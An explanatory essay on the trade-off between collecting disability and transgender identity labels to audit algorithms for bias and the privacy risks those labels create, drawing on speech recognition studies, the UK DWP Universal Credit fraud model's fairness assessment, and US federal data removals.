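# Collecting disability and transgender identity labels to measure algorithmic harm: visibility against privacy

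## What is an identity label, and why does measuring harm seem to require one?

Companies and public bodies use automated systems to transcribe speech, screen job applicants, check faces and rank patients for care. These systems can work well for nearly everyone and still fail a particular group, such as disabled people or transgender people. To find such a failure, an auditor usually needs identity labels, which are recorded values that mark a person as belonging to a group. The auditor can then count how often the system fails each group. But an employer, a relative or a government might use the same labels against the people they describe, and the labels can remain after the audit ends.

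### How an average hides a failure

For example, *Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech* (Alsayegh and Masood, 2025) tested eight commercial speech-to-text services on recordings of eight people with dysarthria, a speech disorder caused by neurological conditions such as cerebral palsy. It scored each service by word error rate, which is the number of words substituted, dropped or inserted divided by the number of words in the correct transcript. Such services routinely stay below 5% on typical speech, according to a published benchmark that the study used without remeasuring it. The leading services had error rates of 1 to 2% for speakers with mild dysarthria, but no service got below 51% for speakers with severe dysarthria.

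Only four of the speakers had severe dysarthria, and the services date from September 2025, so the exact figures will not hold for every speaker or for newer products. Still, one unusual speaker can't explain the failure, because even the best understood of the four had an average error rate of 49%.

A company could run such a service for years and see nothing wrong in its overall figures. *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (Barocas, Guo and colleagues, 2021) shows why with a test set of 100 cases. The system gets all 90 cases from group A right and all 10 from group B wrong, so its overall accuracy is 90% even though it is useless to everyone in group B.

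Real groups are often far smaller than one in ten. Dysarthria affects an estimated 170 people in 100,000. At that rate, a service with 100,000 users would have 170 with dysarthria. If all users spoke the same amount, and the error rate was 5% for everyone else, the overall error rate would be 5.09% even if the rate was 60% for all 170 users with dysarthria. If the service got every word wrong for those 170 users, the overall rate would rise only to 5.16%.

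The arithmetic is general. Write *p* for the group's share of users and *r* for an error rate:

$$r_{\text{overall}} = r_{\text{rest}} + p\,(r_{\text{group}} - r_{\text{rest}})$$

The difference in brackets is the gap between the two groups. Here a gap of 55 percentage points, multiplied by a share of 0.0017, adds less than a tenth of a percentage point to the average. The smaller the group, the worse its treatment can be without noticeably changing the average.

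The standard remedy is disaggregated evaluation: computing the error or outcome rate separately for each group and comparing the results. Let $m_i$ be the error that the system makes on person *i*, let $A_i$ be that person's identity label, and let $n_a$ and $n_b$ be the numbers of people with labels *a* and *b*. The gap is then

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{n_a}\sum_{i:\,A_i=a} m_i \;-\; \frac{1}{n_b}\sum_{i:\,A_i=b} m_i$$

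An auditor can find each $m_i$ by testing the system, but the label $A_i$ has to come from somewhere else. Without it, the auditor can't tell which errors belong in which sum, so measuring harm seems to require a label.

A performance gap between groups needs interpretation even when the labels are perfect. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, prove that the best possible predictor will often perform unequally when groups differ in their underlying circumstances, such as how common a disease is. Equal performance is therefore an unreliable sign of fairness, and a gap does not by itself show that the model is unfair. This matters less for transcription, where a person whose words are transcribed wrongly half the time is badly served whatever the cause. They also warn that the comparison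 may be invalid if the people in the test data do not represent their group. That warning applies to any system, and it matters for identity labels because people who agree to carry one may well differ from people who refuse.

### Three ways to get a label

Andrus and Villeneuve (2022), in *Demographic-Reliant Algorithmic Fairness*, distinguish three sources of identity labels, each with its own drawbacks. In self-identification, the person supplies the label, usually by choosing from a list. In ascription, someone else assigns it based on what they see, hear or read. In inference, a statistical model predicts it from other data.

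| Source of the label | Accuracy | Completeness | Cost | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-identification | Probably the highest | Often poor, because many people decline to answer | Explaining the purpose, legal risk | Least risk: the person knows that the record exists |
| Ascription | Much lower; some traits cannot be seen at all | Good | Paid labellers, too expensive for large datasets | The person has no say and may never know |
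| Inference | Riskiest when used alone | Good, even for millions of people | Low | The person has no say and may never know |

Practitioners often infer people's traits because it is cheap and because, in many fields, the law forbids asking about a trait but not estimating it. The savings can be temporary, because companies risk a public backlash when the guessing comes to light. Andrus and Villeneuve cite the example of Facebook, which inferred its users' "ethnic affinity".

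Ascription is sometimes the right tool. If a recruiter turns away applicants who look transgender, the harm depends on how they look to the recruiter, which an outside labeller can approximate better than a self-report form can. For most other questions about transgender people, ascription and inference are poorly justified. Quaresmini and Zanotti (2025), in *Fairness through Feedback*, argue that gender depends on how people understand themselves, while a face shows at best features that correlate with sex, along with choices of style. Better cameras or more training data would not make that self-understanding visible in a face.

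Scheuerman, Paul and Brubaker (2019), in *How Computers See Gender*, collected 2,450 Instagram portraits, 350 for each of seven gender hashtags, and ran them through four commercial gender classifiers. On average, the classifiers were right for 98.3% of the photos tagged as women, 97.6% of those tagged as men, 87.3% of those tagged as trans women, and 70.5% of those tagged as trans men. They were never right for the three non-binary hashtags because they could answer only "male" or "female" or an equivalent pair.

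The researchers could compute these gaps because people had tagged their own pictures, a form of self-identification. If an auditor had taken the labels from one of the classifiers, roughly three in ten of the trans men would have been mislabeled as women, and the audit data would have contained the error the audit was meant to detect. Scheuerman and his co-authors did not store usernames, and they destroyed the images after the analysis.

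### Why companies usually lack the labels

Andrus, Spitzer and colleagues (2021) interviewed 38 practitioners from 26 organisations about their attempts to test products for bias in *What We Can't Measure, We Can't Understand*. Thirty-four of the practitioners worked at for-profit technology companies. Almost all described access to demographic data as a significant barrier. Companies that gathered their own data nearly always had data on gender and age, but few practitioners had direct access to data on race, except in hiring, health care and some financial services.

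Privacy law was one reason. Legal teams took guidance from European law, which gives some categories of data extra protection, even though most of the participants worked in the United States. They also applied a general rule against collecting data without a proven need, which is hard to satisfy when the purpose of the data is to find out whether a problem exists.

Even anti-discrimination law discouraged companies from collecting the data, because a company that measures a gap and has no plan to close it has produced evidence that could be used against it in a lawsuit. Several participants said it was easier not to collect the data. Others feared bad publicity, because users who already distrust a company with their data will ask why it now wants to know their race.

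When companies did ask, few people answered. One participant from finance said optional surveys got an extremely low response. When a social media team asked its users about giving more information, users suspected that the company would use the answers to decide what to hide from them. A few practitioners also doubted that their own employers would use the data only for bias testing.

Many people do not fit the broad categories on a form, but more detailed categories leave too few people in each for comparisons to reach statistical significance. A participant from health care worried about the patient who becomes an "N of 1", the only person in a category, whom the data cannot help clinicians treat.

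Andrus and colleagues recruited people who already worked on fairness or data policy, so their findings come from organisations that had at least begun to examine the problem. Even in these organisations, what teams tested depended heavily on the data they already had. One participant said their team prioritised gender because it was the attribute they could act on. That does little for transgender people, because the label "female" covers transgender women along with all other women. One company's form offered "male", "female", "unknown" and "custom", and the participant who worked with it warned that "custom" could not be read as "non-binary".

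### Why disability and gender identity are harder cases

The best-known disaggregated evaluations compare Black people with white people, or women with men. Those groups are large, and outsiders often guess a person's race or sex by sight, rightly or wrongly. Disabled people and transgender people form smaller groups, and their disability or gender identity is harder to guess by sight.

In *AI Fairness for People with Disabilities*, Trewin (2018), an accessibility researcher at IBM, explains that disability, unlike race and sex, has no short list of values. All three are protected characteristics, meaning traits on which the law forbids discrimination. Trewin follows the United Nations convention on disability in treating disability as a mismatch between a person's needs and their surroundings. On this view, a blind applicant may face no barrier in an accessible online test but a severe one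 in a badly built test. Impairments also vary in kind and intensity, often change over time, and can occur together.

Disabled people as a whole are a large group, about one in five Americans by the census estimate that Trewin cites. The trouble starts when an auditor asks which of them a system fails. Guo, Kamar and colleagues (2019), in *Toward Fairness in AI for People with Disabilities*, went through the main types of AI system and listed likely failures:

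- face analysis for people with Down syndrome
- gesture recognition for people with tremor
- pedestrian detection for wheelchair users
- spelling correction for people with dyslexia

These were hypotheses for testing, but they show how little the groups have in common. A single score for everyone labelled "disabled" averages over all of them, so it can hide a failure in one group just as the overall score did. Guo and colleagues add that learning algorithms may treat members of a small group as outliers even when the data include them.

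Trewin gives the example of a job that attracts 1,000 applicants, 50 of them disabled, from whom an automated system picks 20 for interview. Equal selection rates would put one disabled applicant on the shortlist. Suppose that five of the 50 use a screen reader or magnifier, and that the online test is not fully accessible. The system counts their slow answers against them, and none of the five is shortlisted. The shortlist can still include one of the other 45 disabled applicants and so pass a check for equal selection rates.

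Looking at the five separately would not settle the matter either. At a selection rate of 2%, a fair system would pick none of them about nine times in ten. To prove the harm, an auditor would need many more such applicants, each with a label detailed enough to record screen reader use.

The central account for gender identity is *Fairness for Unobserved Characteristics* (2021), by Tomasev, McKee and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind. They observe that most fairness methods assume someone has recorded the relevant trait. They call sexual orientation and gender identity "unobserved characteristics" and trace the missing data to several causes that call for different responses. Sometimes nobody thought to ask, and adding a question to the form would help. Sometimes the answer would endanger the person or the law restricts its collection, so adding a question could do harm. And sometimes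 no form can capture the trait, because people's understanding of their gender can shift over time and between settings.

An identity label, including one for disability, can be correct when it is collected and wrong later. *A Cross-Community Agenda for Speech AI* (Teleki, Wenzel and colleagues, 2026) describes identities as neither discrete nor constant, and gives progressive dysarthria and gender fluidity as reasons why a person's voice may change.

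Answering a question about identity can also expose someone. An interviewer usually gets an impression of an applicant's sex or race without a form, but a form that records Asperger's syndrome or a gender transition may be the first place an employer could learn of it. Trewin cites a field experiment in which job applications that mentioned a spinal cord injury or Asperger's syndrome in the cover letter drew 26% fewer positive responses from employers, although neither condition was likely to affect productivity in the job. Outing someone means revealing, without their agreement, that they are transgender or have a disability they had not disclosed. Tomasev and colleagues write that when others expose queer people's gender identity or sexual orientation, those people can lose work or schooling, be assaulted and, in some countries, be persecuted by the state. Inferring identity carries the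 same danger, because software that guesses gender identity from clinical notes may single out patients who never told their doctors.

### The case for visibility and the case for privacy

People who want the labels collected begin their argument with the 5.09% figure. The company reports it truthfully, and the users its product fails have only their own stories as evidence against it. Withholding disability status from the system does not protect disabled people. In Trewin's example, the system has no data on who uses a screen reader but still excludes those users based on their response times. Tomasev and colleagues find the same problem in medicine, where datasets often omit sexual orientation and gender identity to protect patients. If a model then serves queer patients worse, nobody can measure by how much.

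On this view, deciding not to count a group also means deciding who gets help. *Between Statistical Invisibility and Surveillance* (León-Giraldo, Salamanca and Quevedo, 2026) reports that in the twelve months to January 2026, about 360 US federal data collections dropped at least one measure of gender identity or sexual orientation. Officials processed 83% of these removals as "non-substantive" changes. A group can therefore disappear from the figures that budgets depend on without any clinic closing or any right being repealed.

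The case for privacy starts with the risk to the individual who discloses a label. That risk begins at once and the disclosure can't be undone, whereas an audit benefits the group only later, and only if somebody fixes the problems it finds. Andrus and Villeneuve note that most collection efforts must at some stage tie the sensitive fact to a particular person. In 2022 they judged the methods for measuring unfairness under privacy constraints to be experimental and little used. A promise to use labels only for good also does not stop someone who breaks it, and the people with most to fear from a list are those a hostile employer or government would use it to find. León-Giraldo and his co-authors, who press for better official statistics, accept much of this. They deny that every system should collect gender identity or that more data is always better.

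In *No-Shot Text-to-Speech*, Francis, Netzorg and colleagues (2026) tested six voice-cloning systems, which imitate a speaker from a few seconds of audio. They compared speakers who identify as not cisgender with speakers they assumed were mostly cisgender. Human listeners judged the imitations of the first group less faithful for two systems, more faithful for three and about the same for one. Automated similarity measures often did not match the listeners' judgments. For one of the two systems that listeners rated less faithful for the first group, the measures showed either no difference or a slight advantage for that group.

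Nobody would have learned that the automated measures could mislead in this way without recordings of self-identified transgender speakers. The researchers found only one suitable dataset, and it held 14 such voices, too few to support many conclusions about transgender speakers in general. They want better data, made with the communities concerned, but warn that a large, well-labelled public collection of these voices would raise the potential for abuse.

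## What harms came to light where labels existed, and were they repaired?

A disaggregated evaluation can reveal a gap between groups, but someone with control over the system still has to close it. Much can happen between those two steps, as a British test of a benefits fraud model shows. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which runs the benefits system, built the model, tested it for unequal treatment and decided what to do about the results.

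### The fraud model for Universal Credit advances

Universal Credit is Britain's main benefit for people who are out of work or on low incomes. New claimants who can't cover their bills before the first payment can ask for an advance, which they later repay. In the year to March 2025, the department paid 1.4 million advances worth £0.8 billion.

Universal Credit claimants once had to attend a face-to-face appointment before they got an advance. When the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) let people apply online, fraudsters exploited the change. *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* (Trendall, 2026) cites the National Audit Office's figure of 100,000 suspected fraudulent claims in about 18 months, worth between £98 million and £147 million. The department introduced its anti-fraud model in 2021 as one of several controls.

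DWP described the procedure in its December 2025 public record of the *Universal Credit Advances Model*. The model learned from the outcomes of past requests. For each new request, it uses details from the claim to compute the probability of fraud. High-risk requests go to an employee, who reviews the available evidence and approves or declines the advance. The employee doesn't see the score or know that the model made the referral. DWP also mixes in some requests that the model rated low risk, so that staff don't assume every case is suspect.

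The department's fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (DWP, 2025), covers requests from April 2024 to March 2025. Analysts kept one randomly chosen request per claimant, so that nobody counted twice. For each group they computed two ratios against a comparison group, always the largest one available:

$$R_{\text{referral}} = \frac{P(\text{referred} \mid \text{group})}{P(\text{referred} \mid \text{comparison})} \qquad R_{\text{correct}} = \frac{P(\text{refused} \mid \text{referred, group})}{P(\text{refused} \mid \text{referred, comparison})}$$

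The first ratio compares how often the model flags people in different groups. The second compares how often staff agree with the flag, because the department counts a referral as correct when the employee refuses the advance. A ratio of 1 means no difference, and the department calls a gap "notable" when the ratio is below 0.80 or above 1.25.

| Group | Comparison group | Referral ratio | Correct-referral ratio |
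|---|---|---|---|
| Reported an illness | No reported illness | 0.37 | 0.55 |
| Claiming as a couple | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Aged 16 to 24 | Aged 35 to 44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 55 to 65 | Aged 35 to 44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Aged 66 and over | Aged 35 to 44 | 49.24 | 0.23 |

The figure of 49.24 is based on very few people, because most people of that age can't claim Universal Credit. Those who can made up 0.1% of the data. The ratio for people aged 55 to 65 is more reliable. The model referred them nearly three times as often as people aged 35 to 44, and staff upheld their referrals a little over half as often as those of the younger group.

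The model was 63% less likely to refer people who reported an illness, and when it did refer them, staff were 45% less likely to refuse the advance. Campaigners had feared that these people would be treated worse than others.

### How the department read its own figures

The department treats a result as good when both ratios are above 1 or both are below 1. The results for illness and couples meet this test because both ratios are below 1. The result for non-UK nationals does not, because the model referred them more often while staff upheld the referrals at about the usual rate.

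An invented example shows what this rule misses. Suppose that for every 1,000 requests in the comparison group, the model refers 100 and staff refuse 40 of those. The other 60 people did nothing wrong, as far as staff could tell, but had to go through a check. Applying the published ratios to 1,000 requests from each group gives these results:

| Group | Referred | Refused | Referred, then approved |
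|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison group | 100 | 40 | 60 |
| Reported an illness | 37 | 8 | 29 |
| Claiming as a couple | 83 | 8 | 75 |
| Non-UK nationals | 227 | 88 | 139 |

On these assumptions, an honest claimant with an illness has about half the usual risk of a needless check. But referrals of ill claimants are also much less reliable, with staff refusing 22% of the referred requests instead of 40%. Couples pass the department's test even though they face more needless checks than single people. The department published ratios and not the underlying rates, so the true numbers could differ. Even so, ill claimants would face fewer needless checks than others unless staff refused more than 79% of the referred requests from people without an illness.

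The model therefore treats ill claimants fairly if fairness is judged by the burden on honest claimants, but not if the state should need equally good grounds to suspect anyone, because its grounds for suspecting ill people were weaker. The results for nationality were the reverse. Suspicion was equally reliable across groups, but honest claimants in one group bore more than twice the burden of those in the other. The department's rule doesn't specify which standard applies, and its assessment gives no reason why ratios pointing in the same direction should count as fair.

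The figures also depend on the employee's decision being right. If staff wrongly refuse an advance to someone who struggles to produce documents, the assessment counts the referral as correct. A wrong refusal could matter more than the check itself, which delays an approved advance by a median of one day. A refused claimant can ask again, and the refusal doesn't automatically end the wider claim.

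### What the department could not test

British equality law protects nine characteristics, including race, sex, religion, sexual orientation, disability and "gender reassignment", the law's term for the characteristic that protects transgender people. The department tested only one of the nine, age, which it could calculate from dates of birth.

For the other eight, the department would have needed answers to an optional equality questionnaire that claimants see when they apply. It analyses a characteristic only if at least 70% of people gave an answer other than "prefer not to say". Too few of the claimants whom the model had referred as high risk gave such an answer, so a ratio based only on those who did could have been misleading. The department found no other data that could directly replace the missing answers.

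So nobody can tell from the assessment whether the model refers transgender claimants more often. It might, because someone who has changed their name may have records that don't match, and a model trained on past fraud could treat a mismatch as a warning sign. Outsiders can't check this guess because the department withholds the details of the data it used to develop the model. Even a complete questionnaire might identify too few transgender claimants for a reliable comparison.

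Disability is a less clear-cut case. The figures for reported illness come from a question put to every claimant: "Do you have any disabilities, illnesses, or ongoing conditions?" The department warns that someone can answer yes without meeting the legal definition of disability, and that the figures support no conclusion about any protected characteristic. The question also groups claimants with blindness, depression and diabetes under one label, so a low average referral rate could hide a high rate for one of these groups. Some of the reported illnesses may also be invented, since fraudsters lie about their circumstances.

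Computer Weekly's *DWP 'fairness analysis' reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* describes the department's earlier analysis, from February 2024, which listed disability among the characteristics tested and found statistically significant gaps for all of them. The campaign group Big Brother Watch explains the apparent change in *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions' Rights at Risk*. The department had used reported illness as a proxy for disability. The later assessment used the same measure but no longer claimed that it represented disability. This was more accurate, but it left the department with no figure for disabled people, whom it has a legal duty to consider.

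### The department's decision and its critics

The department concluded that there were "minimal concerns" of discrimination and kept the model running. It cited the human decision, the short delay and the finding that referred requests were 2.9 times as likely to prove fraudulent as requests in a random sample. It promised to retrain the model to reduce the gaps for age and nationality, then repeat the analysis. It proposed no change for claimants who reported an illness, because the result for that group had passed.

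The department released even this much only after critics pressed hard for it. In an earlier annual report, it had said only that its analysis raised no immediate concerns, and it withheld the details, saying they could help fraudsters. The legal charity Public Law Project complained about this in *DWP's annual report leaves many questions about AI and automation unanswered*. The charity then obtained the February 2024 analysis under freedom of information law, but so much was blacked out that readers could not tell whether the model flagged disabled people more or less often than others.

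The secrecy also meant that critics had to guess the direction of the gap. In *DWP needs to assess bias in its automated systems says committee*, Public Law Project wrote that one of the department's systems had discriminated against people with disabilities. The later figures for reported illness suggest the opposite about referrals, although they cover a different period and use an imperfect label. If the department had published the direction in 2024, both sides could have argued about the actual problem sooner.

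The new figures do not answer every objection. Amnesty International told Parliament's Public Accounts Committee that the department may have built systems that are "untestable for discrimination", and that it uses this limitation to excuse itself from its legal duty. Amnesty blames the design of the data systems, which is only partly fair, since claimants can leave the questionnaire blank and may have good reasons to. But the department chose to run the model without a way to test it for most protected groups, and it could have looked for one, such as a separate survey of a sample of claimants.

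Caroline Selman of Public Law Project questions whether the benefit justifies the risk. Trendall reports that the department told the committee the model had directly saved less than £5 million over three years, from about 7,000 requests that staff refused. The department replies that its controls as a whole prevented far more fraud. That may be true, but it supports the whole set of controls and offers little support for this model. Big Brother Watch wants the government to stop using any tool with unexplained bias.

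The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which protects the rights of European citizens living in the UK, looked into the treatment of foreign nationals and closed the matter in August 2026. It explains in *DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (IMA, 2026) that the department had shown it classified information and assured it that the model does not use nationality as a risk factor. This assurance doesn't answer the concern, because a model can refer one group more often without using the group's label if other details in the claim differ between groups. The department's own ratio for non-UK nationals was 2.27. The IMA may have seen evidence that explains the gap, but the public can't assess it.

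According to Trendall, the department planned to describe the retraining in an assessment of the model's effectiveness. Parliament lists a letter about that assessment from the department's most senior official to the committee, dated 10 July 2026 (*Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions*, 2026). Only a second set of ratios, calculated in the same way, could show whether the retraining narrowed the gaps.

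### When the test data can also repair the system

Speech recognition has a better record of repair. The recordings that reveal a recogniser's errors can also be used to train it to make fewer, and companies want their products to work for more customers.

For *From User Perceptions to Technical Improvement* (2023), Lea, Huang and colleagues at Apple surveyed 61 people who stammer. The respondents wanted to use speech recognition but found that it often cut them off or misunderstood them. Then 91 people who stammer recorded voice commands and dictation, which the researchers used to distinguish two faults. The system mistook a pause or a blocked sound for the end of the sentence and stopped listening, and it transcribed repeated sounds as extra words.

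The researchers adjusted how long the system waits, changed how it chooses between possible transcripts, and removed repetitions from the output. Cut-offs fell by 79.1%, and the word error rate fell from 25.4% to 9.9%. Besides revealing the gap, the recordings showed that cut-offs and transcription errors needed different repairs.

For dysarthria, the main effort is the Speech Accessibility Project at the University of Illinois, which collects recordings from volunteers with speech disabilities and shares them with researchers and large technology companies. *Community-Supported Shared Infrastructure in Support of Speech Accessibility* (Hasegawa-Johnson et al., 2024) used the project's first release, which contains recordings of 211 people with dysarthria associated with Parkinson's disease. A speech recogniser had an error rate of 3.4% on typical speech and 36.3% on the speech of 42 other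 people with the condition. After further training on the project's recordings, its error rate for those 42 people fell to 23.7%.

The project then opened a competition with more than 400 hours of speech from over 500 people with various speech disabilities. The winning system in 2025 reached an error rate of 8.11%. That figure isn't directly comparable with 23.7%, because the speakers and the starting systems differed. But 12 of the 22 teams beat the baseline, a widely used recogniser, so the improvement didn't depend on one team's method.

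A better competition result doesn't mean that the products on people's phones have been repaired. The commercial services that Alsayegh and Masood tested in September 2025 still failed speakers with severe dysarthria. The competition's average combines results for people with mild and severe conditions, so it could hide poor results for the speakers those services failed. An auditor would need the product's results by severity to know whether the repair reached those speakers.

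These projects got their labels from volunteers who knew what they were recording and why, so no company had to add a disability field to its customers' accounts. This approach works because speech recorded for research resembles the speech that the product will process. Volunteers can't stand in as easily for benefits claimants, whose treatment depends on the details of real claims.

### Transgender users and removed posts

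Social media companies know which posts they remove but usually don't know which users are transgender. For *Disproportionate Removals and Differing Content Moderation Experiences for Conservative, Transgender, and Black Social Media Users*, Haimson, Delmonaco and colleagues (2021) instead asked users about their identity, their politics and any posts or accounts that platforms had taken down. They compared how often each group reported removals and read the descriptions of the removed material.

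Transgender people, Black people and political conservatives all reported more removals than other users. The three gaps looked alike until the researchers examined users' descriptions of the removed posts. Conservatives often described posts that broke the platform's rules, such as misinformation or hate speech. Transgender users often described posts that followed the rules but were removed as adult content, or posts about transgender and queer life. Black users often described posts about racism.

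The labels were essential, but they could not show which removals were mistakes. To judge that, the researchers needed to know what was in the posts, and they had only the users' own descriptions. People remember some removals better than others and may judge their own posts kindly. A platform could check the finding against its logs, but only if it knew which accounts belonged to transgender people, and many users would have good reason not to tell it. The survey avoided that danger by collecting labels without giving them to the platforms, but the researchers who held the evidence could not change the moderation.

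In January 2023 the Oversight Board, which reviews moderation decisions at Meta, overturned the removal of two Instagram posts by a couple who are transgender and non-binary. The posts showed them bare-chested with their nipples covered and discussed transgender health care. The board told Meta to rewrite its nudity rules so that they treat people equally regardless of sex or gender. The case exposed a badly written rule without anyone having to label Meta's users. But two posts aren't enough to measure how many other people the rule affected, or whether a new rule would reduce that number.

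### What disappears when a government withdraws the label

The United States has recently removed many of the questions that make such comparisons possible. On January 20, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14168, which made it federal policy not to recognise transgender, non-binary or intersex identities. The White House budget office told agencies to make their forms comply with the order.

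In *Removal of Sexual Orientation and Gender Identity from Federal Data Collections*, Bouton and Redfield (2026) of the Williams Institute, a research centre at the University of California, Los Angeles, traced the order's effects over the following year. They compared questionnaires and official filings from before and after it. Roughly 360 data collections lost at least one measure of sexual orientation or gender identity, and 338 of these lost a question on gender identity. The total includes 36 national surveys and 27 systems that track the population over time. For 16 of the collections, the evidence was indirect, such as published results that no longer mentioned transgender people.

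Agencies also went further than the order required. They removed a question on sexual orientation, which the order did not mention, from fifty collections. The National Youth Tobacco Survey kept its question but reduced the possible answers to "straight or heterosexual" and "not heterosexual", so researchers can no longer tell bisexual teenagers from gay ones. Ten collections that had contained such measures ended altogether, including a study of how to extend a national HIV survey to transgender women.

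The most direct loss for measuring harm was in 23 collections that had let people report bias by asking why someone had treated them badly. Of these, 22 dropped gender identity as a possible reason. People abused for their gender identity can still fill in the forms, but the resulting statistics will not show why the abuse happened.

The Treasury Department removed gender identity and sexual orientation as separate entries under "sex" on a form, while confirming that employees could still bring claims on those grounds as sex discrimination. The change will make it harder to count complaints from transgender employees.

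Agencies sometimes restored a gender identity question where a law named that characteristic. In March 2025 the Justice Department's statistics bureau asked to drop a question from the national crime survey about attacks motivated by the victim's gender identity, and interviewers began to skip it. Two months later the bureau put it back. A 2009 hate crime law names gender identity, and another statute requires the bureau to report on hate crime. Bouton and Redfield found a similar reversal for a form used in employment discrimination complaints. Most gender identity questions had no such legal protection, and agencies could drop them with little public notice. Only 34 of the removals went through the formal public comment process.

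These collections matter to auditors, though most had nothing to do with auditing algorithms, because a company's own figures mean little without an outside count to compare them with. If 0.2% of a company's job applicants say they are transgender, an auditor needs population figures to tell whether transgender people are staying away or declining to answer. The missing years of data will also be hard to recover, since nobody in 2028 can go back to 2025 and ask people how an official treated them.

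Some of the removals may seem a relief for privacy, because a form without the question creates no new record, and it is alarming for a government that denies that transgender people exist to keep lists of them. But dropping a question does not erase the answers people have already given.

### Does measuring a harm help to end it?

The most fundamental objection is that an accurate measurement can still direct attention to the wrong problem. Bennett and Keyes (2019), in *What is the Point of Fairness?*, argue that fairness tests check whether a system treats people the same when they differ only in disability. If it doesn't, engineers add data or adjust the model. The tests do not address whether the system should exist, who controls it or why disabled people were already at a disadvantage.

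One example is software that diagnoses autism from children's faces and movements. Researchers train it on data from children who already have a diagnosis, and doctors diagnose white boys more readily than other children. The software may therefore miss autistic girls and autistic children of colour. A fairness test would detect this, and more varied training data might fix it.

Bennett and Keyes think the repaired software could still do harm. It would strengthen doctors' authority over autistic people, who already have little say in how others define them, and give more children a label that can expose them to harmful treatments meant to change their behaviour. If Bennett and Keyes are right to dispute the researchers' assumption that an early diagnosis helps the child, a fairer system would spread the harm more evenly.

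Their second example is computer vision that describes the world to blind people. Such software recognises household objects less well in poor and non-Western homes. Correcting that would help blind people there, but it would also improve a technology that police can use for surveillance. The benefit to blind people could make the technology harder to criticise. Bennett and Keyes also worry that users will defer to the device even when their own judgement is better.

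Their argument fits the benefits case well. If the department retrained its model until every ratio in its table equalled 1, ill and healthy claimants would come under suspicion at the same rate, and staff would uphold that suspicion equally often. Nobody could learn from those figures whether people without money for food should have to wait for a fraud check, or whether a model that saves less than £5 million in three years is worth running.

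The argument is weaker for speech recognition. Someone with a stammer who wants to dictate a message has an interest in a system that doesn't cut them off. A person can ask wider questions, such as why a bank makes its customers talk to a machine at all, and still benefit from the lower error rate today. Bennett and Keyes accept that applying a fairness principle is better than doing nothing, but they object to people stopping there.

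Those who favour measurement reply that harm is easier to deny when nobody has counted it. The department's conduct supports them. It did not test race, sex, sexual orientation or religion in its February 2024 analysis, yet Computer Weekly reports that it declared "no immediate concerns of unfair treatment" for them, on the grounds that the same safeguards covered everyone. For age and nationality, where it had published figures, it had to admit that the model was not working as well as expected and promise to retrain it, though it did not have to stop using the model.

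Measuring harm led to the most progress in repairing it when the people who found the fault could also change the system, and when a lower error rate was clearly better for everyone. Apple's researchers had both advantages. Haimson and colleagues could describe wrongful removals but had no access to the platforms' rules or software. The department fully controlled its model, but it also chose the standard for judging it, and a stricter standard might have forced it to give up a tool it wanted to keep.

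The same problem is about to return on a larger scale. In October 2026 the MP Ben Spencer asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation, and at what rates by protected characteristic. The reply, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), gave no rates and said the department does not use AI to refer claims directly for fraud investigation. Four weeks later, IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported that the department was testing a model to choose existing claims for review, with staff making all the decisions. Big Brother Watch expects the review programme to reach more than two million people by the end of the decade. Unless more claimants answer the equality questionnaire, or the department finds another source of labels, it will not be able to say how that model affects transgender people either.

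## Who is counted, and how good must the count be?

Even if every benefits claimant filled in an equality questionnaire, the count would depend on how officials had worded the questions. In an American test, one choice of wording and cutoff classified nearly four times as many people as disabled as another did. In England and Wales, a confusing census question led to some people being wrongly recorded as transgender. An auditor who relies on such labels needs to know whom they leave out, whom they include by mistake, and how much error would make the audit unreliable.

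### Six questions about disability

The American Community Survey (ACS) is the US Census Bureau's largest household survey and the main source of local disability figures. Since 2008 it has included six yes-or-no questions about difficulty with everyday activities, and it counts a person as disabled if the answer to any of them is "yes". One member of a household can answer for the others, so some of these labels come from a relative.

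In October 2023 the Bureau proposed replacing the questions with a set written by the Washington Group on Disability Statistics, which more than 90 national surveys and censuses already use. Young (2023), in *Census Bureau Evaluation of Proposed Changes to the ACS Disability Questions*, compares the two sets:

| | Current ACS questions | Washington Group questions |
|---|---|---|
| Hearing | Deafness or serious difficulty hearing | Difficulty hearing, even with a hearing aid |
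| Walking | Serious difficulty walking or using stairs | Difficulty walking or using steps |
| Thinking | Serious difficulty concentrating, remembering or making decisions | Difficulty remembering or concentrating |
| Topic found in only one set | Living independently | Communicating |
| Possible answers | Yes or no | No difficulty, some, a lot, cannot do at all |

The Washington Group leaves out the word "serious" and uses graded answers to measure severity. In trial interviews, a man whose pinched nerve troubled him more on some days chose "some difficulty" with walking. So did someone who expected to recover fully from foot surgery. A person who had the use of only one limb after a stroke chose one of the two stronger answers.

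The Bureau then tested both sets in 2022 on a national sample of 120,000 addresses. Some households received the current questions, and others received the graded ones plus a question about living independently. The Washington Group recommends counting people as disabled if they report at least "a lot of difficulty" on any question. The Bureau also tried a lower cutoff of "some difficulty".

| Share of people with a disability | Current questions | Graded, "a lot" or worse | Graded, "some" or worse |
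|---|---|---|---|
| Any disability | 13.9% | 8.1% | 31.7% |
| Hearing | 4.0% | 1.7% | 11.7% |
| Seeing | 2.6% | 1.7% | 16.3% |
| Thinking | 5.2% | 2.3% | 15.3% |
| Walking | 7.4% | 4.3% | 16.0% |
| Self-care | 2.5% | 1.4% | 5.7% |
| Living independently | 5.9% | 3.4% | 9.6% |

The Bureau judged the new questions by how consistently people answered them in a second interview and how often they left them blank. It treated the change in the number of people counted as disabled as information only. The new questions passed, although the results on consistency were mixed. Fewer people changed their answers, but this is partly to be expected when fewer people count as disabled. An index that adjusts for group size was worse for disability overall.

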